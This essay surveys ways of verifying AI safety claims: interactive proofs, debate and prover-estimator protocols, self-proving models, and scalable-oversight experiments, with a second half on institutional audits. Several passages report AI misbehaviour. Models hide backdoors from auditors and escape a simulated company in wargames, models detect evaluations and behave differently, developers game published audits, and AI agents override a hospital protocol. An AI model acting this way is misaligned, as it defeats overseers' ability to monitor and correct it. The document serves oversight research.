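Suppose the prover falsely claims that no input is harmful, so that the sum is 0. It cannot send 3X in round 1, because the values at 0 and 1 must now add up to 0. Two different linear formulas agree for at most one of the 101 possible choices of x, so with probability at least 100/101 the prover must defend another false claim in round 2. The same happens in round 3. V then computes g itself and detects the false claim. The prover succeeds only if, in some round, V picks a number at which the two formulas agree, which has probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

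In general, with n variables, each raised to a power of at most d, and a prime p in place of 101, the error is at most nd/p. Suppose a program reads 300 bits and deletes the file when a logical formula with 1,000 clauses is true. Each variable has a power of at most 1,000. We choose p above 2^300 so that the number of harmful inputs cannot be a nonzero multiple of p. The error is below 10^−84, and V needs 300 rounds instead of trying 2 × 10^90 inputs.

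The protocol shifts the work to the honest prover, which may still have to go through all those inputs. This lets a weak verifier check a great deal. *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes.

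One such problem is whether a program with a fixed amount of memory ever deletes the file. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess on large boards to argue that supervision is intractable, because a fast supervising algorithm would require P to equal PSPACE. This limit applies to a supervisor who works alone, not to one who can question a strong enough player. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive certification to model checking, in which a tool works out which states a system can reach.

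### Two provers and programs that halt

A verifier can check more with two provers that cannot communicate than with one, because it can compare their answers. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result by László Babai and colleagues. With two such provers, a verifier can check a computation of T steps in time that grows only with a power of log T, plus slightly more than the time it takes to read the input. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check a computation that takes exponential time.

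In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen extended this to every computation that halts. Their two provers cannot exchange messages either, but they share entangled quantum particles, which give correlated results when the provers measure them. The verifier is an ordinary computer. If program p halts, some pair of provers can convince the verifier with probability as close to 1 as we like. If p runs forever, any two provers fail to convince it at least half the time. The verifier's running time depends on the length of p but not on how long p runs.

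The result is called MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of claims with proofs of this kind, and RE is the class of semi-decidable claims. The proof has roughly this form:

1. By asking about their measurements, the verifier can make the provers generate much longer questions for themselves than it could ask directly. A short game can thus stand in for an exponentially longer one.
2. In game number n, the verifier runs p for n steps and accepts if p halts.
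3. Otherwise it plays the short version of game number 2ⁿ. To do this it needs its own program text, which it can obtain in the same way as the diagonal program does.
4. If p never halts, the provers would need an unlimited amount of entanglement to win more than half the time, so they cannot do it.

The equation also implies that such proofs cover only semi-decidable claims. To check a claim, an algorithm can try larger and larger strategies for the provers until it finds one that succeeds more than half the time, which happens exactly when the claim is true. The claim "p deletes the file at some point" is semi-decidable, so it has such a proof whenever it is true. The claim "p never deletes the file" is not semi-decidable, so no such protocol works for it, even with provers of unlimited power. Many individual safe programs still have ordinary proofs of safety.

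### Debate

In the sum-check example, V could evaluate g at x = 10 and y = 7 because the claim was a mathematical formula. But a human judge who can say whether an action is acceptable with a switch on or off can't say whether it is acceptable with the switch set to 10. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box, such as human judgement. Adding a competing prover avoids this limitation.

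Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this kind of competition in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Suppose Alice claims that a program does not delete the file in its first trillion steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice states what the memory contains after half a trillion steps. Bob says which half she got wrong, and they repeat this with that half. After 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it, so Bob can't win if Alice is right about the whole run.

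Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. The proof still works if some steps depend on a human's opinion, because the judge only has to give that opinion. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the last step. In practice, debate also depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

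"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value, whereas most statements in an ordinary argument are harder to check.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

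In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater may split an easy question into hard subclaims. At least one of them is false, but neither debater can tell which.

Suppose a program reads a 256-bit number, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and deletes a file if the result equals a stored value. Each possible output comes from exactly one input, so exactly one input triggers the deletion. This short argument proves the program unsafe. Alice claims that it is safe. She divides the inputs into a thousand ranges and claims that none contains the trigger. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false, but if he has to choose one to challenge, he has only a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. The rules cannot let him say only that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest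 Bob could say that about any correct argument.

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, avoids this by making Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited time. One version adds *cross-examination*, which lets participants question separate copies of each debater. In that version, a constant number of human judgements is enough for any polynomial-time computation. People judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

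A constant number of human judgements can still be large. In the version for judges whose answers vary, a number K measures how strongly the result depends on small changes in those answers. K is about 1 for a computation that asks one question and repeats the answer. Even then, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this one rarely try to keep the constants small, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a practical number of samples would be enough.

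It also assumes that people could check the whole argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Alice's argument about the 256-bit program fails the first assumption, because a complete version would have to cover about 10^77 inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

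In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's thousand subclaims a probability of 99.9%. These estimates allow for one false subclaim on average, so they do not support her conclusion that all of them are true. Alice cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, because as far as she can tell, each range has one chance in a thousand of containing the trigger. An honest Bob can produce these estimates with about as much computation as Alice uses, and he wins on average.

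This protection can also make the protocol reject true claims. Suppose another program is safe on all thousand ranges, and Bob again estimates 99.9% for each. His estimates are almost right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them because it requires every subclaim to be true. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. A lack of stability doesn't make it approve false claims, because completeness depends on stability but soundness doesn't.

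An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and corrected the error.

### One prover and spot checks

All these debates need two capable AI systems with a real incentive to oppose each other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic in some settings and return to a single prover. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that one prover is not enough for some computations that consult a black box. For example, if a result depends on many human judgements all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

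Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample. If more than 1% of the prover's reported judgements are wrong, 300 random checks have a less than 5% chance of missing every error. Further checks make sure that the prover is reporting answers to the right questions. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers means little. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

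A few wrong answers can often change the result for a safety claim, even with majority votes. Suppose a plan is safe only if all of its thousand steps are harmless, and five people judge each step. Three wrong answers out of 5,000 can change the result if they are about the same step. A random sample would need to cover about 63% of the answers, or more than 3,000 judgements, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. Asking one person about each step takes only 1,000 judgements. The same plan would give an unstable argument in prover-estimator debate. One bad step is enough to delete a file, so a method for checking such claims cannot ignore rare errors.

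### Models that prove single answers

A verifier can also check each of a model's answers without establishing whether the model is reliable in general. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models* in 2024. Such a model learns to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

For example, suppose a model states that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies the equation

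$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

The verifier checks the equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 252 and 198 also divides the left side of the equation, so it must divide 18. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 18. These checks don't depend on how the model found its answer.

Chen and colleagues explain that self-proving models have the usual soundness guarantee, which covers every false answer and every prover. The models' completeness guarantee is weaker because a model only has to succeed on most questions from a given distribution. A failed proof leaves the user without an answer but does not make the verifier accept a wrong one. Löb's theorem is no obstacle because the model does not have to prove that all its proofs are sound.

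The method needs a verifier for the kind of question the user asks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that people design the verifier by hand in this line of work, and explores learnt verifiers instead. A learnt verifier could cover questions that nobody has formalised, but it may make mistakes. People may too, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) criticises most work in this area for assuming that whoever checks an answer does so correctly.

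### Experiments with weaker overseers

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people answer hard questions about short stories, but a 2023 study using the same collection of questions found that it did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations the 2023 researchers gave for the difference: their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judges could question the debaters, and the judges could not read the story at all. Debate may therefore help mainly when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks.

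In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and overseen. They had language models play four games and rated each model separately in each role, using the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games for each one it loses. They then fitted curves relating these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

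They used the curves to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of intermediate models.

| Game | What the stronger side does | Overseer | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | hides its role and eliminates other players | five villagers who vote on whom to remove | 13.5% |
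| Debate | argues for opposing answers | a judge who reads the debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | hides a harmful change in a program | a model that audits the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | tries to escape from a fictional AI company | a monitoring model | 9.4% |

Even the figure for debate is not reassuring, because a judge who picks one of two answers at random is right half the time. Adding intermediate models also has a drawback, because every step has to succeed. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. This version of the regress of verifiers does not involve undecidability, and more reliable steps would improve the result.

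Success in the code game depended on both whether a backdoor worked and whether it escaped the auditor's notice. To work, a backdoor had to pass the program's original tests and give a wrong output on an input that the attacking model chose. More capable models succeeded more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

All these rates also depend on how each game was set up. In Wargames, a third model decided what happened during five simulated months and whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape differs from a real one, and that their debaters could not collude against the judge, as more advanced ones might. They used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed, so the estimates for larger gaps are extrapolations.

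### Which failures are diagonal

A failure is diagonal if it would remain even with a judge who never errs, a precisely stated question and all the evidence. The lack of a general protocol for "p never deletes the file" is diagonal. A program can simulate a debate about itself, including the debaters and a computable judge, and delete the file if the verdict is "safe". A sound debate cannot approve this program, even if its debaters are far more capable than any existing system.

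As the earlier deadline example showed, a diagonal program that has to act within T steps does not defeat a verifier that takes longer than T steps. In a debate, the debaters have to take that long, but the judge can do very little work, because the program cannot obtain the verdict without also doing the debaters' work.

None of the failures in the experiments required a diagonal program. An auditor that misses a working backdoor has made a mistake, since running the program on the attacker's chosen input would show the wrong output. In Wargames, nobody had defined escape precisely, so the verdict depended on the narrator's interpretation. Judges who could not read the story had to rely on the evidence the debaters chose to quote. With obfuscated arguments, a competent judge with a precise question and all the evidence can still miss the flaw. In the 256-bit example, anyone with enough computing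 time could find the false subclaim by trying every input.

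## Institutions that verify others and themselves

Courts, scientific journals and regulators accept some claims and not others, so we can ask whether one of them could be total, sound and complete. Spivack's *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge* claims that no single institution can be all three, and applies this to courts, peer review and the governance of AI. The theorem belongs to a self-published programme of 93 papers that, as Spivack describes it, runs from logic through quantum mechanics to consciousness. He reports that Lean has checked the proofs. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions accurately describe a court.

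### Two theorems about institutions

Spivack, in *Research Abstracts*, treats an institution as a group of *roles* with a shared protocol. Each role covers certain claims and abstains on the rest, and the protocol accepts no claim on which every role abstains. The first theorem has two hypotheses, which supply the two steps of the earlier derivation of Rice's theorem from Kleene's recursion theorem. *Anti-decider closure* means, roughly, that if the institution can correctly judge whether each program is safe, then a procedure of the same kind can replace every safe program with one that deletes the file, and every other program with one that stops. This holds if the institution follows an algorithm. The *fixed-point premise* then implies that some program behaves the same as the program that replaces it. That program would be safe exactly when it is unsafe, so no institution that meets both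 hypotheses can correctly judge the safety of every program.

The theorem applies to a court only if some algorithm could reproduce the court's verdicts and the court hears claims about arbitrary programs. For example, software sellers might promise by contract that their programs never delete a particular file, and buyers might ask the court to confirm this. A court that always answered correctly could solve the halting problem. Real courts avoid this with a burden of proof, under which a claimant who cannot prove a claim loses. Such a court can finish every case and still be sound, but it rejects true claims that nobody can prove.

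The theorem does not cover an institution that faces only finitely many possible claims, such as a regulator that accepts applications of at most a million pages.

The second theorem gives a minimum number of roles. If the claims fall into k groups and each role covers claims from only one group, an institution needs at least k roles to cover every claim, because with fewer roles some group would be left uncovered. For example, if claims about an AI system concern computer security, biology or finance, and each auditor understands only one of these fields, the institution needs at least three auditors.

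The number k comes entirely from the assumption. An auditor who understands both security and finance violates it, and anyone can raise k by dividing the claims more finely. Spivack concludes that a single global body for AI governance structurally cannot be the final judge. But the bound counts roles, not organisations, so one body with three departments could meet it. By the first theorem, if the claims cover the safety of every program, no number of roles that follow algorithms can soundly accept all the true ones.

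### Whether outside verification escapes the limit

Spivack writes that his theorem about self-certification "does not constrain what external verification can achieve". This is correct for the theorem as he words it, which concerns a system's internal procedures. But, as explained earlier, Rice's theorem still applies to a verifier outside the system. It also applies to a panel whose members all follow algorithms, if a fixed rule combines their findings into one verdict, because the members and the rule together form a single algorithm with its own diagonal program.

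Spivack partly concedes this with what he calls a "meta-barrier". If we treat a society of verifiers and its protocol as one system that tries to certify itself, the original limit returns. In fact, the limit applies even if the panel never judges itself.

An outsider who knows that a verifier is sound can still approve that verifier's diagonal program. But an outsider who follows an algorithm has a diagonal program too, so every sound verifier can be improved on.

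Spivack also presents a theorem that no system can certify every possible upgrade of itself. He infers that no version in a chain of self-improving AI systems can guarantee that the next version is safe. This does not follow, because a system that cannot judge all upgrades may still have a proof about a particular upgrade, as the theorem prover Milawa does before it switches to a new checker. Spivack notes that total self-certifiers can exist for restricted claims, where the fixed-point premise fails.

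### What diverse auditors add

Spivack, in *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good — It Is Structurally Necessary*, argues that only verifiers with different coverage can certify more together than each does alone. Three auditors of the protected file illustrate this:

- Ana accepts programs whose text contains no command that touches files or launches other code.
- Ben runs each program in a sealed copy of the computer and accepts if it stops within a million steps without deleting the file.
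- Cara uses a static analyser that records ranges and whether numbers are odd or even. It gives up on very long programs.

| Program | Safe? | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| a very long weather simulation that runs forever and has no file commands | yes | Ana |
| raises two counters together a thousand times, deletes the file if they differ, then stops | yes | Ben |
| counts upwards in twos forever and deletes the file if it reaches 7 | yes | Cara |
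| raises two counters together forever and deletes the file if they differ | yes | nobody |
| deletes the file after two million steps | no | nobody |

A panel that accepts a program when any of its three members does will accept the first three programs. It is sound because each member is sound, and it accepts more programs than any one of them. It still misses the fourth program and its own diagonal program. A panel of three copies of Ana would accept only the first program.

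Suppose Ben gets careless and accepts any program that has not deleted the file after a million steps, whether or not it has stopped. He then accepts all five, so the panel approves the program that deletes the file, which shows that one unsound member is enough to make the whole panel unsound.

The panel could instead require two acceptances. It would then reject the last program, which only Ben accepts, and approve the first and third, which Ana or Cara also accepts. It would no longer approve the second. In general, if at most t members are unsound, a panel that requires t + 1 acceptances is sound, because at least one of the members who accepted must be sound. However, requiring more acceptances lowers the panel's coverage.

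The best rule also depends on whether the auditors make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three auditors wrongly approves a certain kind of unsafe program one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the panel approves such a program 27% of the time when it needs one acceptance, 2.8% when it needs two, and 0.1% when it needs all three. If all three always err on the same programs, the panel approves such a program 10% of the time under every rule. Spivack likewise warns that redundancy gives no protection when failures are correlated, and concedes that diverse verifiers can all be wrong together.

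He calls diversity a consequence of the diagonal barrier, but his theorem that identical verifiers cannot improve on one another concerns a finite set of claims, where that barrier does not arise. The theorem follows directly from the way he combines verdicts. It also leaves out ways similar auditors can help each other. If two auditors with the same training each have time to read only half of a program, together they may approve a program that neither could approve alone. They can also catch each other's mistakes, which a model of perfectly sound verifiers does not include.

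### Constitutions that amend their own amendment rules

Lawyers discussed self-reference in institutions long before these theorems about AI. Many constitutions include a clause on how to amend them. Suppose the clause requires a two-thirds vote, and parliament uses such a vote to replace it with a clause that requires three quarters. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that the new clause cannot derive its validity from the old one, because the two contradict each other, and a conclusion validly drawn from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them. He proposed that there must be an unwritten higher rule under which people obey the amending authority until it names a successor, and then obey the successor.

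The American philosopher Peter Suber replied that legal systems do amend their own amendment clauses, and these changes are valid because people accept them as law, whether or not logic permits the derivation. Adding dates to the rules can also remove the contradiction, since the two-thirds rule then holds until the change and the three-quarters rule holds afterwards.

The puzzle resembles the problem of an agent that has to prove its successor would act safely before approving it. Parliament has an easier task because its vote can make the new clause valid, even if the clause is a bad rule, without proving anything about it. The puzzle involves self-reference, but nobody in it reverses a verdict, so it is not a diagonal argument.

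### Gödel in the courtroom

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Law* (Brown and Greenberg, 1992) applies a diagonal argument to law. Some writers in Critical Legal Studies, a movement that emphasises how much legal rules leave open, had suggested that mathematical logic proves them right. Brown and Greenberg argue that for any reasonably powerful formalization of law, one can construct a proposition that it cannot resolve. They conclude that legal reasoning cannot be automated and must ultimately depend on human judgement.

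A consistent formalization that includes enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, has a Gödel sentence. But that sentence may be only about numbers and have no bearing on disputes over rent or injuries. Human judges have no general method for settling such sentences either, so Gödel's theorem does not show that judges can do what a machine can't.

Dow (1993), in *Godel and Langdell*, objects that legal and mathematical reasoning are fundamentally different. He argues that law is indeterminate because it contains several separate sets of norms rather than one coherent system, and that legal theory should explain how to choose among them. Garon, in *Fuller and Godel*, objects more directly that Gödel's incompleteness applies only to formal systems, and so not to law. A government might, however, write some of its law as a formal system, for instance to calculate taxes by computer.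 Gödel's theorem would then apply to that part if it were expressive enough, but a rule that only adds up incomes and looks up a rate is easy to decide.

Legal rules can also be indeterminate for reasons unrelated to Gödel. Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, argues that neither examples nor words can fix a rule, so precedents and statutes do not constrain which outcomes are legally correct. Any finite list of decided cases does fit many rules that give different results in the next case. But this is true whenever people try to learn a rule from examples, and they still usually agree on how to apply "no vehicles in the park" to a lorry.

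### Deciding by authority and revising later

Courts, unlike proof systems, can settle a question by ruling on it. Since 1804 the French Civil Code has forbidden judges to refuse to decide a case because the law does not address it or is unclear. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Court is infallible only because it is final.

Suppose a contract states that the seller owes €100 exactly when the court does not order the seller to pay. If the court decides only by asking what the contract requires, either answer is wrong. But the court can end the dispute by declaring the clause void or simply issuing an order. A final ruling on who owns a house likewise settles legal ownership, even if critics think the judges misread the statute. A ruling that a program is safe does not make it safe, because the ruling does not change whether the program deletes a file. The authority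 to decide therefore helps an AI regulator assign duties and penalties, but not predict what a system will do.

The freedom to revise also lets an institution eventually be right about every program. It could declare every program safe at first and withdraw the declaration if the program deletes the file, so it would change its mind at most once about each one. A diagonal program that deleted the file in response to the first declaration would not defeat it, because the institution would then withdraw the declaration and be right from then on. This works well when a later correction can undo the harm, as when someone can pay money back, but it does not restore a deleted file.

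### A theorem about total transparency

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, claim that no sufficiently expressive system can be totally and soundly transparent about itself. They add a predicate Trans(x), meaning that the system has disclosed the sentence with code x and that this sentence is true. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ for which

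$$\sigma \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Trans}(\ulcorner\sigma\urcorner)$$

This is a version of the liar sentence. According to the theorem, Trans cannot satisfy both of these conditions: everything transparent is true, and every sentence is either transparent or not transparent.

As stated, the theorem is false. The second condition holds for any predicate in ordinary logic. A predicate that applies to nothing satisfies both conditions, and describes a system that discloses no sentences. The proof also assumes that the system must disclose σ because σ is true, but neither condition requires this completeness. If we require the system to disclose every truth and nothing false, the argument works and becomes Tarski's undefinability theorem.

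Alpay and Alakkad conclude that some opacity is necessary for consistency. They propose giving σ no truth value, as Kripke does with the liar sentence. But a public body can promise to publish all its documents without contradiction. If one document consists of the sentence "This document is not published", the body can publish it, and the sentence is then false. A contradiction arises only if the body also promises that everything it publishes is true.

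They also argue from Kleene's recursion theorem that anyone who knows the exact rule an evaluator uses can design behaviour that satisfies the rule and defeats its purpose. This is a serious problem for audits, but exploiting a known rule often requires no self-reference. If an auditor approves every model that passes a hundred published questions, a developer can get a model approved by training it on the answers.

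### A theorem about responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present an "Accountability Incompleteness Theorem" for groups in which people and AI agents influence each other. One of their examples is a hospital where AI agents reallocate ventilators against the doctors' protocol and a patient dies. They ask how to divide responsibility for an outcome and require that:

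- only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility;
- nobody's share exceeds the probability they could assign to the outcome, given what they knew and did;
- at least one person or agent bears more than a trivial share;
- all the shares add up to 1, which is what the paper means by completeness.

They then measure how often each AI agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two numbers for each agent and call the smallest product Λ. For certain outcomes of a feedback loop with n members, a lemma limits each member's share to 1 − Λ. The total is then at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 if

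$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With one doctor, two AI agents and Λ = 0.8, each can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, so 40% is left over.

This is a counting argument, like showing that three people who may each contribute at most €20 can't pay a €100 bill. The agents form a loop because each affects the next, but no claim refers to its own verdict. The threshold is easy to compute, and Tibebu and Shemtaga call it decidable. They compare their result to impossibility theorems about voting, which is a closer comparison than the one with Gödel that the word "incompleteness" suggests.

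The lemma cannot hold in general. Suppose the only possible outcomes are that the patient lives or dies, and only members of the loop affect which happens. In the three-member example, the lemma implies that the doctor can assign each outcome a probability of at most 20%. But the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

The second requirement causes trouble even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone on the way home and hits someone. If nobody else affected the outcome, the requirement lets the driver bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and nobody bears the other 99%. Courts do not reason this way, because a risk can be both small and plainly unacceptable. Some legal rules also assign liability without requiring foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss joint-and-several liability, which allows an injured person to claim the whole amount from any one of those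 responsible. AI agents may well make responsibility harder to assign, but this theorem does not show that they make it impossible.

### Who audits the auditor of an AI developer

From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. A developer makes claims about its safety measures, an auditor checks them, and somebody else, perhaps a state agency, a court or a second auditor, has to decide whether to trust the auditor. None of them has to judge every possible program, so the process can fail for much more ordinary reasons than undecidability.

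One risk is *capture*, in which an auditor comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, also earned millions of dollars from Enron for consulting. Rules about who appoints and pays the auditor can reduce this risk.

Lack of access can also prevent verification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing ways of governing AI. The simplest system it covers is COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer kept the method secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify it and allowed judges to use it only with warnings. COMPAS predicts little better than untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could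 assess it if they had access. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence before it authorises medical devices that use AI, and can order recalls afterwards. Advisory committees and Congress scrutinise the FDA, and Rost rates its accountability as strong.

Access may not be enough to verify the most capable models. Rost reports that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to their parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. A model that behaves well only during tests depends on recognising them, so it would have no way to behave differently if the auditor could make tests indistinguishable from normal use. A diagonal program may look similar, but it responds to the verifier's verdict itself, so it defeats the verifier even when it cannot tell a test from normal use.

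Rost finds more strain where AI systems are more capable relative to their overseers. But one person made all the ratings, and the most capable systems in the sample were also subject to some of the weakest rules. Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot show whether the strain comes from the difference in capability or from the weak rules.

A second auditor can check the first without repeating the whole audit. Suppose the first auditor has approved 100 claims, of which 10 are false. If the second auditor picks 20 at random and checks them correctly, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 90%. A third could sample the second's work. But if the auditors all use the same flawed test, they will approve the same false claims. The second auditor should therefore check some claims by a different method, such as reading the developer's internal logs where the first relied on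 the model's answers.
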